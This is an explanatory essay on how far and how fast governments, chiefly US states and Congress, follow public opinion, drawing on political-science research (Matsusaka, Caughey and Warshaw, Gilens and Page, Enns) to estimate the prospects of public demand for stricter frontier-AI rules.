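# How responsive governments are to public opinion about AI, and how fast

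## What it means for a government to respond to public opinion

Since at least the 1960s, political scientists have tried to measure how closely laws in representative democracies match what citizens want. In the recent case of artificial intelligence (AI), most poll respondents say they want stricter rules. If a legislature then requires AI companies to publish their safety plans, the public may have got what it wanted. But it may also have got much less than it wanted, or the legislators may have meant to pass the law anyway, or the companies may have accepted it to avoid a tougher one. Two people who disagree about whether a government responds to public opinion may therefore be measuring different things.

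The rules at issue mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. No single government controls that work. In the United States, cities and counties control land use, so they can refuse permission for a data centre, a building full of computers on which companies train and run their models. States can pass laws on safety, consumer protection and liability that bind companies doing business there. Congress can legislate for the whole country and can override state laws on the same subject, a power known as preemption. The federal government also controls exports, including those of the advanced chips that AI needs. The European Union makes law for companies that sell in its market, wherever they are based. A majority might therefore get what it wants from a county board but nothing from Congress.

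### Two measures

Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes. To estimate it, researchers put opinion and policy on numerical scales and fit a straight line:

policy = a + b × opinion

The slope, b, is responsiveness. If b is 0, policy is the same whatever the public thinks. If b is 1 and both scales use the same units, a public that wants one unit more gets one unit more. The constant, a, captures a steady push in one direction unrelated to opinion. The full equation also has an error term, since many other things affect policy. Researchers can compare places, to see whether states with more liberal residents have more liberal laws, or compare a single place at different times.

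Congruence is whether a policy or a vote matches what the majority wants. For one legislator voting yes or no on one bill:

congruence = 1 if the vote matches the majority in the district, and 0 if it does not

A legislature's congruence is the average of these scores, which is the share of its members' votes that matched what their constituents would have wanted.

The two measures do not have to rise and fall together. *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) shows this with an example about the minimum wage. Two governments, A and B, both have a minimum wage of $11. The public in A wants $10 and the public in B wants $8. Then opinion in both places moves up by a dollar, to $11 in A and $9 in B. Government A keeps its minimum wage at $11, while government B raises its minimum wage to $12.

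Measured by the slope, government B is fully responsive. Opinion rose by a dollar and so did the wage, so b is 1. Government A ignored the change, so its b is 0. But people in A now have exactly the wage they want, while the wage in B is still $3 higher than people there want. The constant in the formula captures this gap, and for B it is 3.

Minimum wages in the United States show a similar pattern, but with the error in the opposite direction. In *Responsiveness without Representation*, Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019) estimated the minimum wage that residents of each state wanted, in dollars, and compared it with the actual one. States whose residents wanted higher minimum wages did have them, but in every state the wage was lower than residents wanted, by about two dollars on average. In *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship*, Simonovits and Bor (2023) repeated the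 exercise for four years between 2014 and 2021, when Americans came to want markedly higher minimum wages. Averaged across the states, the minimum wage kept pace with opinion, so the gap stayed about the same size. In many states, though, the wage lagged behind opinion and the gap grew. Other states closed the gap, which required the actual wage to rise by more than the wage residents wanted, meaning a slope above 1 in the formula.

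To test how often the choice of measure matters beyond this one policy, Matsusaka studied laws where legislators and their constituents had voted on the same text. Twenty-three American states let citizens force a referendum on a new law by collecting signatures. He assembled 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws challenged this way in 10 states, on subjects ranging from same-sex marriage and payday lending to hunting wolves from aeroplanes.

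Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The slope across all the votes was 1.08, so each additional percentage point of support in a district was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance that its legislator voted yes. Votes were clearly related to public opinion, but about a third of them went against the district majority.

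Matsusaka then calculated both measures separately for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs of numbers. The slope accounted for less than 1% of the variation in congruence. The steepest slope, 6.71, came from the North Dakota senate's 2015 vote to allow corporate dairy and pig farms, yet only 35.6% of those votes matched the senators' districts. This can happen when the few senators who vote no come from the districts most opposed to a bill, which makes the slope steep, while many others vote yes even though their districts also oppose it, if somewhat less strongly.

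The comparison between laws that voters went on to keep and laws that they repealed is perhaps the most damaging for the slope. One would expect legislators to have represented their districts better on the laws that survived, and by congruence they did: 79.6% of votes matched, against 48.8% on the repealed laws. The slopes pointed the wrong way, at 2.69 for the surviving laws and 3.20 for the repealed ones. (Matsusaka estimated these two slopes within each law and chamber, so they are not comparable with the overall 1.08.)

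The 66% figure is probably lower than it would be for all laws, because people collect signatures against laws they dislike, so the sample leans towards cases where legislators had misjudged or defied their voters. The referendum also came months after the legislature's vote and followed a campaign, which may have changed some minds. All the slopes compare districts at one moment, so they do not test how well a slope describes change over the years. Matsusaka himself allows that a slope may be the right tool for that.

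Assessing governments' response to public opinion about AI therefore requires both measures. Responsiveness is whether governments move when opinion moves and how long they take, while congruence is whether people end up with the rules they want. Congruence is much harder to establish on AI. A minimum wage is set in dollars, but "stricter rules" has no such scale, so a poll in which most people ask for them shows which way they want policy to move but not how far. A weak law passed after opinion hardened would count as responsive but might still fall far short of what the majority wanted. Congruence is easier to judge where people have given their opinion of a specific proposal, such as a bill or ballot measure.

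### Influence and coincidence

Even a strong link between opinion and policy does not prove that opinion caused the policy, because politicians may have persuaded the public instead. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested whether politicians can do this with the help of eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state. The researchers first surveyed voters in each district about several current disputes, including the minimum wage, marijuana and policy towards undocumented immigrants. The legislators then wrote on official letterhead to a random selection of these voters. Some letters took a position, always one that the recipient did not already share. About a week later, the voters answered what looked like an unrelated telephone survey.

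Voters who had received such a letter were more likely to hold the legislator's position than those who had not, and they thought no worse of the legislator for having disagreed with them. A letter with a long argument worked no better than one that did little more than state the position. The experiment covered one party in one state, and a week is a short time, so it cannot show how much of the general agreement between publics and politicians arises this way. But these issues were familiar and contested, and opinion on the details of AI law is probably no harder to move.

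An event can also influence the public and politicians at the same time. If an AI system caused a serious accident, voters might demand a law and legislators might pass one because the same news reports alarmed them both. The legislators might have done the same if nobody had polled the voters. Checking whether opinion changed before policy helps address this problem. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) studied the American states from 1936 to 2014 and found that the liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in how liberal its policies were. This is better evidence than a comparison at a single point in time, because a law passed next year cannot have caused this year's opinion. It isn't proof, though, because something else, such as a change in the economy, could affect voters quickly and legislatures slowly.

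Officials may also be following somebody else who happens to agree with the public. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that Americans on middle and high incomes often support a policy to different degrees, but the policies most popular with one group tend to be the most popular with the other. As a result, policy ends up roughly where it would if officials followed only the middle class, even on issues where the two groups diverge. That pattern does not show whom officials were following. The same problem arises whenever a powerful group and the general public want the same thing. If most voters and most defence officials both favour limits on the export of AI chips, the adoption of those limits is very little evidence that voters influenced the decision. Cases where the public and the powerful disagree are more informative, but they are harder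 to find.

The cleanest way to isolate the influence of public opinion is to choose at random which officials learn about it. Butler and Nickerson (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, 2011) did this in New Mexico in 2008, when the legislature met for a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because the two groups were chosen at random, neither persuasion by politicians nor a shared reaction to events can easily explain the difference.

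Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that the analysis did not account for legislators talking to one another. Some of those who received nothing may have heard the results from colleagues. This would usually make an effect look smaller than it was, and it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The experiment also concerned spending proposals on which the legislators had little information about local opinion. It gives good reason to think that some legislators will follow their constituents once they know what the constituents want, but it does not show what they would do under heavy pressure from the other side.

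### How opinion changes policy

A shift in public opinion can change policy in two main ways. In adaptation, officials already in office change course in response. In partisan selection, voters elect a different party, which then changes policy. Adaptation can begin as soon as officials notice the shift, whereas partisan selection has to wait for an election and then for the winners to legislate.

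Caughey and Warshaw found that party control of state government accounted for only a fraction of the link between opinion and later policy. Responsiveness was gradual, and they concluded that much of it came from incumbents adapting to opinion. They inferred this from what party control left unexplained, which could overstate how much incumbents adapted. If voters replace a legislator with a more moderate member of the same party, policy may change even though party control has not and no incumbent has adapted.

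Matsusaka's companion article on the same referendum votes, *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2025), supports that suspicion. When a legislator's general ideology conflicted with the district's opinion, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. If fear of losing the next election kept legislators in line, they should have matched their districts more often when their seats were closely fought, when they were free to stand again, or when their votes drew more media attention. Matsusaka found no reliable sign of any of these effects. He argues that legislators represent their voters mostly because voters choose people who already share their views.

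The two findings can both be true, because Matsusaka looked at individual votes on 33 contested laws, while Caughey and Warshaw looked at how policy changed over eight decades. A legislator could defy the district on a particular bill and still move with opinion over a career, and party leaders could stop bringing forward bills that had become unpopular. Still, Matsusaka's evidence weakens the idea that an incumbent will reliably change a vote because a majority in the district disagrees. For AI, much then depends on whether the parties take clearly different positions. If they don't, changing the party in power can do little for voters who want stricter rules, and those voters have to rely on incumbents adapting or on finding different candidates within the parties.

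Adaptation depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people, especially when they vote. A legislator who ignores the majority view on an issue risks losing only those in the majority who would vote differently because of it. If 70% of a district mildly favour a rule and 5% oppose it so strongly that they will vote on nothing else, siding with the 5% may be safer. Low salience also gives organised interests, such as companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups, more room to influence policy, because they follow a bill closely whether or not the public does. A large poll majority for stricter AI rules does not by itself show how many of those people would change their vote to get them.

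## How often and how fast policy follows majority opinion

American majorities get the policy they want between half and two-thirds of the time, by most estimates, which is only a little more often than chance. On average, policy moves towards opinion over decades more than years. These averages cover hundreds of issues, so how well they apply to AI depends on how far single issues vary from them.

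### How often majorities get their way

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in Americans' preferences between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the method with the example of checking whether spending on space exploration falls over a period when support for it falls. Page and Shapiro found that policy often moved in the same direction as opinion, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than the reverse, but warned against assuming that American government was responsive in all cases.

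Page and Shapiro called a matching pair of changes "congruence", but their measure is closer to responsiveness. It compares only the direction of change, so if the public wanted the space budget halved and Congress trimmed it by 1%, the two changes would match. Some matches will also be luck, because when opinion and policy both change, they would move in the same direction about half the time by chance.

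In *Public Opinion and Public Policy, 1980–1993* (1998), Alan Monroe examined whether majorities got the specific policies they wanted. He used more than 500 survey questions on national policy to determine whether most people wanted a change or preferred the status quo, then checked what the government did. The outcome matched the majority's wish 55% of the time, down from 63% in his earlier work on 1960 to 1979. Matches were more common on salient issues, and also when the majority wanted no change, as one would expect when a new law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. People who want stricter AI rules are mostly asking for something new, so Monroe's overall figure probably overstates their chances.

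The states offer more cases, because fifty governments have to decide the same question. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka (2010) selected ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, from 1988 to 2004. Each concerned an issue on which a state has essentially two choices, such as allowing or forbidding the death penalty. This avoids the problem of scales, since a majority can prefer only one of the two policies. Across 500 comparisons, one for each issue in each state, policy matched the majority's choice 59% of the time.

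The survey was designed to represent the whole country, so for about a third of the comparisons it had few or no respondents in the state. Matsusaka estimated opinion in those cases from the state's general ideology. Without them, policy matched majority opinion in 57% of comparisons. An error in these estimates affects the result only if it puts the majority on the wrong side, which is less likely on the seven of ten issues where the national majority was larger than two-thirds.

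Matsusaka tested whether legislators ignore people who don't vote or don't care much about an issue. State policy matched the majority 58% of the time when only voters' opinions were counted, and 60% when only strongly held opinions were counted. Differences between issues were far larger. State policy matched the majority 88% of the time on same-sex marriage, which most Americans then opposed, but only 32% of the time on term limits for state legislators, which legislators have an obvious personal reason to oppose.

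Policy matched larger majorities more often. When the majority was 60% or less, policy matched it 45% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. The figure was 55% for majorities between 60% and 70%, and 78% for those above 90%. Part of this rise is an artefact, since surveys sometimes misidentify the majority when opinion is almost evenly split. But larger majorities also find it easier to overcome vetoes and other hurdles that require more than half the votes. The match rate rose at every step, so for majorities of 70% to 90% it must have been between 55% and 78%. That range is a reasonable first guess for a proposed AI rule with 75% support, although Matsusaka's issues were mostly social ones and some had been in dispute for decades.

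In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They estimated opinion in each state from national surveys by modeling how opinion varied with demographics and location, then weighting the results to match the state's population. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

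Both results can hold if states need much more than a bare majority before they act. Suppose every state adopts a policy once 65% of its residents support it, and not before. Adoption then depends entirely on opinion, and the slope at 65% is extremely steep. But every state with support between 50% and 65% lacks a policy its majority wants, so congruence will be poor if most states are in that range. In practice, however, Lax and Phillips found that policy followed states' party and ideology too closely, so liberal and conservative states differed more in their laws than in their residents' opinions.

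An issue's salience was among the largest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion in Lax and Phillips's data, along with term limits and the legislature's professionalism (roughly, how well it pays and staffs its members). But policy still went against the majority 41% of the time on Matsusaka's ten issues, all of which were prominent. He points out that controversial issues make government look less responsive than it is, because states also do many things that nearly everybody wants, such as funding police and fire services, and nobody surveys opinion on those. Rules for AI companies are more like the controversial issues.

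Matsusaka later found that legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time on laws that went to a referendum, but that figure is not directly comparable with the ones above. A legislator can vote with the district and still lose. Policy also depends on which bills come to a vote, on governors' vetoes and on the courts, so a state's laws can often differ from what its voters want even when its legislators mostly agree with them.

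There is less research on Europe, but its findings are more encouraging. In *The Opinion–Policy Nexus in Europe* (2019), Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov compared public opinion with existing policy on a varied set of specific issues in 31 democracies. They found a strong relationship between the two, and policy matched opinion to a substantial degree. They found very little effect from the electoral system or from how countries divide power between institutions. That makes it harder to argue that a particular constitution gives people the laws they want, although the same institution might help in one way and hinder in another.

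All these figures treat the public as a single body. Researchers separately dispute whether richer people get the policies they want more often. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that a common way of selecting cases has misled researchers on this question.

### The ten-year half-life

A match between policy and opinion at one moment doesn't show how long people waited for it. The best guide to speed is Caughey and Warshaw's study of the American states from 1936 to 2014. They combined about 300 survey questions into yearly estimates of how liberal each state's public was, and nearly 150 policies into yearly estimates of how liberal its laws were. They measured economic and social issues separately.

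In Caughey and Warshaw's model, this year's policy depends on last year's policy and last year's opinion. They estimated the South separately, which makes sense because for much of the period Southern states kept most Black residents from voting and had only one serious party. For social policy outside the South, the result was:

policy this year = 0.935 × policy last year + 0.036 × opinion last year + other influences

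The 0.935 means that 93.5% of any change in policy carries over into the following year. A high number is expected because laws stay in force until somebody repeals or replaces them. Each unit of opinion adds 0.036 to policy every year.

Now suppose that opinion becomes one unit more liberal and stays there. In the first year policy rises by 0.036. In the second year it keeps 0.935 of that rise and gains another 0.036, which makes about 0.070 in total. Each year adds 0.935 times as much as the year before, so the additions form a geometric series. After k years, policy has risen by:

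0.036 × (1 − 0.935^k) / (1 − 0.935)

As k grows, 0.935^k shrinks towards zero and the total rise approaches 0.036 / 0.065, or about 0.55. Dividing the rise after k years by this final rise gives the share of the long-run effect that policy has reached:

share after k years = 1 − 0.935^k

| Years since opinion changed | Share of the long-run effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 28.5% |
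| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 45 | 95% |

So half of the eventual change takes about ten years, and nearly all of it takes a working lifetime.

The timings are sensitive to the 0.935 estimate. If the true figure were 0.90, half the change would take between six and seven years, and 27% would happen within three years. At 0.96, half would take 17 years, and about 12% would happen within three. The calculation also assumes that opinion shifts once and then stays still, which it rarely does. The opinion and policy scales have no common unit, so the long-run rise of 0.55 does not mean that people eventually get 55% of what they want. Matsusaka makes this objection to all estimates of responsiveness, including those that follow policy over time.

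Caughey and Warshaw attributed more of the response to officials adapting than to partisan selection, so waiting for a change of party explains only a little of the delay. The 6.5% in the first year already includes any adaptation that year, so officials who adapt seem to do so gradually.

According to Matsusaka's review, most studies of adaptation by individual legislators find that incumbents vote somewhat differently after their constituents' opinions change. But Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that members of Congress adopt an ideological position and keep it throughout their careers. Several studies have also found that legislators do worse in elections when they vote against their constituents, but the effect is too small to give them a strong reason to stop.

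Caughey and Warshaw found no clear evidence that direct democracy, in which citizens vote on laws themselves, or campaign-finance rules made states more responsive. Matsusaka agrees about campaign finance but not about direct democracy. He found that policy matched the majority 64% of the time in states where citizens can put their own proposals to a vote, compared with 54% elsewhere. The gap grew to 18 or 19 points when he accounted for other differences between the states.

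This may be another case where the match rate rises but the slope does not. Ballot measures could correct a few laws that legislators would never have changed, such as those on term limits, without making the legislature follow opinion any faster in general. Matsusaka's figures also suggest that the effect depends on the power to amend the state constitution, because legislators cannot undo an amendment without another popular vote. Where citizens could propose only ordinary laws, policy matched the majority 55% of the time, hardly more often than in states with no such process. There are few such states, though, and the difference could be due to chance.

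### Faster estimates for national politics

Studies of the federal government suggest a much quicker response. In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson combined many repeated survey questions into an index of how liberal Americans wanted policy to be, which Stimson calls "policy mood". They compared it with what federal officials did, including votes in Congress, the positions presidents took and Supreme Court decisions. Policy activity followed the previous year's mood and, by their estimate, changed by about as much. House members seemed to adjust in anticipation of the next election, while the Senate's response came more from elections replacing its members.

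The national estimate is a year and the state estimate is a decade because the two studies measured different things. Politicians can change how they vote at once, but the laws in force have built up over decades of votes. If a legislature began to pass liberal laws at twice the usual rate, its activity would change immediately, but most of its old laws would still be there. The national estimate is therefore the better guide to how soon politicians start to vote differently on AI, and the state estimate to how soon the law as a whole changes. Neither fits AI perfectly, because both place opinion on a scale from liberal to conservative, and it is not obvious where a safety rule for AI developers belongs on that scale.

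### The thermostat

Policy can also change opinion. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), proposed that people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and ask for less once the government has supplied it:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is how much more the public asks for. Suppose the public wants regulation at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and it is now at 40, so R is 20. If the government raises regulation to 55, R falls to 5, even though the public still wants 60.

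Pollsters usually measure R, the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have, by asking whether the government should do more or less. A fall in the share of people who want stricter AI rules could mean that the public has lost interest in regulation, or that it has noticed some new laws and is fairly satisfied with them. Researchers also can't infer P*, the level of policy people want, from the answers, because the neutral point depends on the wording. For example, large majorities of Americans have said that the country should spend less on "welfare" and more on "the poor".

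Where public opinion works like a thermostat, support for going further falls as policy expands. If politicians were mainly persuading the public to want what they already planned to do, that support should rise instead. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Policy Representation*, report that the public responds to policy change in many policy areas and in several countries. They argue that this gives policymakers both an incentive to follow opinion and the information they need to do it. In their research on the United States, Britain and Canada, they found that the strength of the process varied with the political system and with how important the issue was to the public.

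Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, built 66 measures of opinion on particular policies. They found that the thermostat model, in which demand for a policy falls as government does more of it, explains how opinion moves on issues where the parties regularly take opposing positions. Most people do not follow legislation closely, but on these issues they can presumably guess the direction of policy from who is in power. The model fails on issues that do not divide the parties and on issues where opinion changes permanently, as it did on racial and sexual equality. If the American parties never settle on opposing positions on AI, demand for stricter rules may stay high even after legislatures have passed some, and politicians could not take continued demand as a sign that the laws were too weak.

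### Sudden change after long stability

A ten-year half-life is a poor predictor of how fast any one law will change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most subjects barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. In their explanation, politicians can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to small circles of specialists, officials and affected companies, who tend to like existing arrangements. When a subject attracts wide attention, outsiders get involved and those arrangements can collapse.

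American nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s a small group of federal officials, members of Congress and companies ran civilian nuclear policy with little opposition. From the late 1960s critics took safety concerns to the courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. After 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, though rising costs were also a major reason. Jones and Baumgartner's *The Politics of Attention* (2005) later found a similar pattern in federal spending. Most yearly changes in a budget category were tiny, but enormous changes were much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

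This need not contradict Caughey and Warshaw, who describe large shifts in policy as the accumulation of small steps over many years. A state's laws taken together can change gradually even if most of the individual laws changed overnight. For example, a legislature might have 100 policies that are out of line with a new majority, each with a 6.5% chance of being completely replaced in any given year and no change until then. On average, the legislature would replace 6.5 of them in the first year, about 18 within three years and about half within ten. The expected share replaced after k years is 1 − 0.935^k.

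For a particular law, the useful measure is the chance of change in a given year, which averages roughly 6.5%. The chance must be much lower for subjects that get almost no public attention and much higher for those that get the most. The average implies an 18% chance within three years, which is a low starting point for AI legislation. Salience or a very large majority would raise that chance, but we can't estimate by how much from these studies. AI also has few existing laws to replace compared with older subjects. That may make change easier, but companies can defend the absence of a law as they would any other status quo.

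Officials' attention seems to follow the public's. *Who Leads?* cites Jones and Baumgartner's finding that Congress held a larger share of its hearings on the economy, health, the environment or foreign trade when more Americans named that subject as the country's most important problem. However, Congress can hold many hearings without passing any laws.

Attention can also lead governments to promote a technology rather than restrict it. Baumgartner and Jones found that bursts of enthusiasm can have as lasting an effect on policy as bursts of criticism. After the Second World War, excitement about nuclear power led Congress to create the agency and the committee that then protected the industry for a generation. A surge of interest in AI could likewise leave behind institutions whose main job is to promote it.

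## Whether the affluent and organised business count for more

The match rates and time lags in the last section are for the public as a whole. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) divided the public by income, added organised interests, and concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on federal policy. The word "independent" matters here, since on their account average Americans often get what they want, but only because richer Americans or interest groups want it too. Several news outlets reported the finding as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not claimed.

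### How Gilens and Page reached their result

Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 on whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. The surveys used different income bands, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income. He then estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent the average citizen, and at the 90th, to represent the economic elite.

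The 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, is not very elite. Gilens and Page defend using it to represent the wealthy by citing a separate 2011 survey, in which the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent.

For organised interests they used 43 groups, drawn from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies and from the industries that spent most on lobbying. They worked out where each group stood on each proposal and combined the positions into one score:

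alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(A + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and A the number against, with a group that has only a mild preference counting as half. The logarithms make each extra group matter less than the one before. The first group in favour adds 0.69 to the score, while the eleventh adds only 0.09.

The outcome was coded 1 if the government adopted the change within four years of the survey and 0 if it did not. Most adopted changes came within two years. Gilens and Page estimated how strongly each predictor was related to adoption, first by itself and then with the other two held constant. All the predictors run from 0 to 1.

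| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences of average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Preferences of the affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Alignment of interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens and the affluent usually agree, so the large estimate for average citizens taken alone (0.64) could reflect the influence of either group. When the model includes all three predictors, the estimate for average citizens reflects only what the affluent and the interest groups do not already explain, which was almost nothing. By these estimates, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47% when interest groups were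 strongly in favour.

Gilens and Page also separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions and the AARP, which represents older Americans. The coefficient for business was 0.43, against 0.24 for the membership groups. A single business group was no more influential than a single membership group, but there were about twice as many business groups on a typical issue, and they seldom opposed each other. Neither kind represented the public well. Business groups' positions correlated slightly negatively with average citizens' preferences (−0.10), and membership groups' positions correlated slightly positively (0.12).

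The three predictors together explain 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggest that better measures of the wealthy and of interest groups would explain more. They may be right, but 7.4% is a small share for a model meant to identify who governs.

### Popular changes that did not happen

Most proposed changes failed, regardless of who has the influence. About 30% of the changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted happened within four years, compared with about 43% of those that 80% wanted. These rates are lower than the match rates in the last section partly because they leave out cases where the majority opposed a change, and usually got its way.

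The affluent got the changes they wanted only slightly more often than middle-income Americans. Bashir (2015), in a review of the "oligarchy" result, found that the government adopted 47% of the changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured, and 52% of those that at least 80% of the affluent favoured. Even proposals with strong support from both the affluent and the interest groups passed only 56% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this to the number of US institutions that can stop a bill. Interest groups add to the effect because they oppose change more often than they support it. Where any of the 43 groups took a side, most of them opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

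A proposed AI rule with 80% public support would therefore have a slightly less than even chance of adoption within four years, before accounting for any lobbying against that specific rule.

### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

Support among middle-income and affluent Americans correlated at 0.94 across the 1,779 proposals. Enns had based his 2015 argument about the middle class on this similarity. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups took the same side on 89.6% of these proposals and disagreed on the other 185.

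| | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The affluent got the outcome they wanted in 98 of the 185 cases (53%), and middle-income Americans in 87 (47%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The affluent also did not always pull policy to the right. For example, they favoured allowing the abortion pill RU-486, which most middle-income Americans opposed. Poor Americans did somewhat worse than either group, mainly because the other two blocked changes that the poor wanted.

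The even split overstates the middle's influence, however, because in these disagreements the middle more often wanted no change, which is the usual outcome. If officials had ignored both groups and adopted 32% of the 185 proposals at random, matching the actual adoption rate, the middle would have won about 98 cases, or 53%. It won 87, so the affluent won about 11 more cases over 22 years than they would have by chance. *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?* (Bowman 2020) also concluded that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence and that researchers should compare how often policy changes. On that measure the affluent have a clearer advantage, with 37% of the changes they favoured adopted, against 26% for the middle, although with so few cases the difference is only just statistically significant.

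Gilens did not dispute that the two groups usually agree. His reply to Enns, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), distinguishes a group's influence over policy from whether it gets the policies it wants. If the middle class gets its way because the rich happen to agree, it has no protection when they stop agreeing. He added that policies the affluent strongly favoured were twice as likely to be adopted as those the middle class strongly favoured. Enns answered that this comparison rested on about 5% of the data and amounted to about 20 different outcomes over more than two decades.

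Enns and Gilens can both be right. Enns's figures matter more for judging how satisfied people should be with the laws they have. But AI may raise new disagreements between ordinary people and the wealthy, and if it does, Gilens's question about whom officials follow when they have to choose will matter more.

### Whether the data can separate the two groups at all

Bashir also challenged the near-zero coefficient itself. He generated artificial data in which middle-income citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, and applied a version of Gilens and Page's method to it. More than 20% of the time, the method estimated these citizens' influence as essentially zero.

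Gilens reran the code and traced this to two steps in the simulation. One had shrunk the true coefficient to 0.30 before the test began. The other had discarded about 95% of the artificial data sets, and those left were unrepresentative, with an average estimated coefficient for the middle of only 0.11. Without those steps, the method produced a near-zero estimate less than 1% of the time. Gilens also pointed out that closely correlated predictors make estimates less precise but do not bias them. His argument about the simulation is the stronger one. In a joint reply from May 2016, now on the political science site Good Authority, he and Page argued that none of the criticisms undermined their central claims.

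Another weakness, which is harder to repair, is the correction Gilens and Page made for survey error. They needed one because an ordinary regression on these data gives implausible answers. A question's wording can push everyone's answers the same way, which makes the two income groups look more alike than they are. The correction lowered the correlation between the groups from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns argued in 2026 that the results depend heavily on the size of this correction, that it was almost certainly too large, and that nobody can know the right size.

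Enns's main target was Gilens's other method, which many researchers have since copied. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points, on the sensible ground that influence is visible only where the groups want different things. Among these, the slope of adoption on support was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor (the 10th percentile). Enns argues that the selection itself flattened the slope for the poor. A made-up example with equal numbers of proposals in each row shows how this can happen:

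| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 30% | 40% |
| The affluent like it more | 50% | 50% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 40% |

Within each type of proposal, an extra 20 points of support from the poor goes with an adoption rate 10 points higher. When the two types are combined, the relationship disappears, because the adoption rate is 40% at every level of support. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns let the two types have different average adoption rates, the slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also built artificial data in which both groups had equal influence. Gilens's method showed no influence for the poor and a great deal for the affluent, almost exactly as it had with the real data.

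That does not establish that the groups have equal influence. Enns also simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, and his own corrected method wrongly indicated that the poor had influence. He concludes that these surveys cannot show which income group officials follow.

Even so, officials adopted proposals more often when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. In Enns's example, 81% of the affluent supported ending the extra tax on some married couples, and the same share supported helping students who could not afford college. Among the poor, 94% supported the college aid and 52% supported the tax change, yet his model gives the tax change better odds of adoption. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked him whether this isn't roughly what people mean when they say the rich have more influence.

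Enns does not think the affluent count for more. In 1986 only 17% of them wanted to cut Medicare, the health programme for older people, compared with 6% of the poor. By the same pattern, that gap made a cut more likely, but this was hardly a victory for the affluent, since most of them opposed it. He suspects that something else, such as business lobbying, the very rich or politicians' own views, helps the same proposals. He may be right, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with a government that gives the poor and the affluent equal weight and listens to nobody else.

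Since the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns combined them and compared the whole public with organised interests, whose positions are distinct enough to measure. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for membership groups. He used a different kind of regression from Gilens and Page, so his numbers are not comparable with theirs. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant, and both seem to matter. These are probably the most useful figures for AI, where the main conflict may be between the public and companies.

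### Parties, donors and the very rich

None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of income. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence does not rise a lot between that income and the very top, and Enns agrees, but no survey of the very rich covers enough policies to test this.

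Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent by neglecting party. Senators followed their own party's voters more than they followed the rich when the two conflicted.

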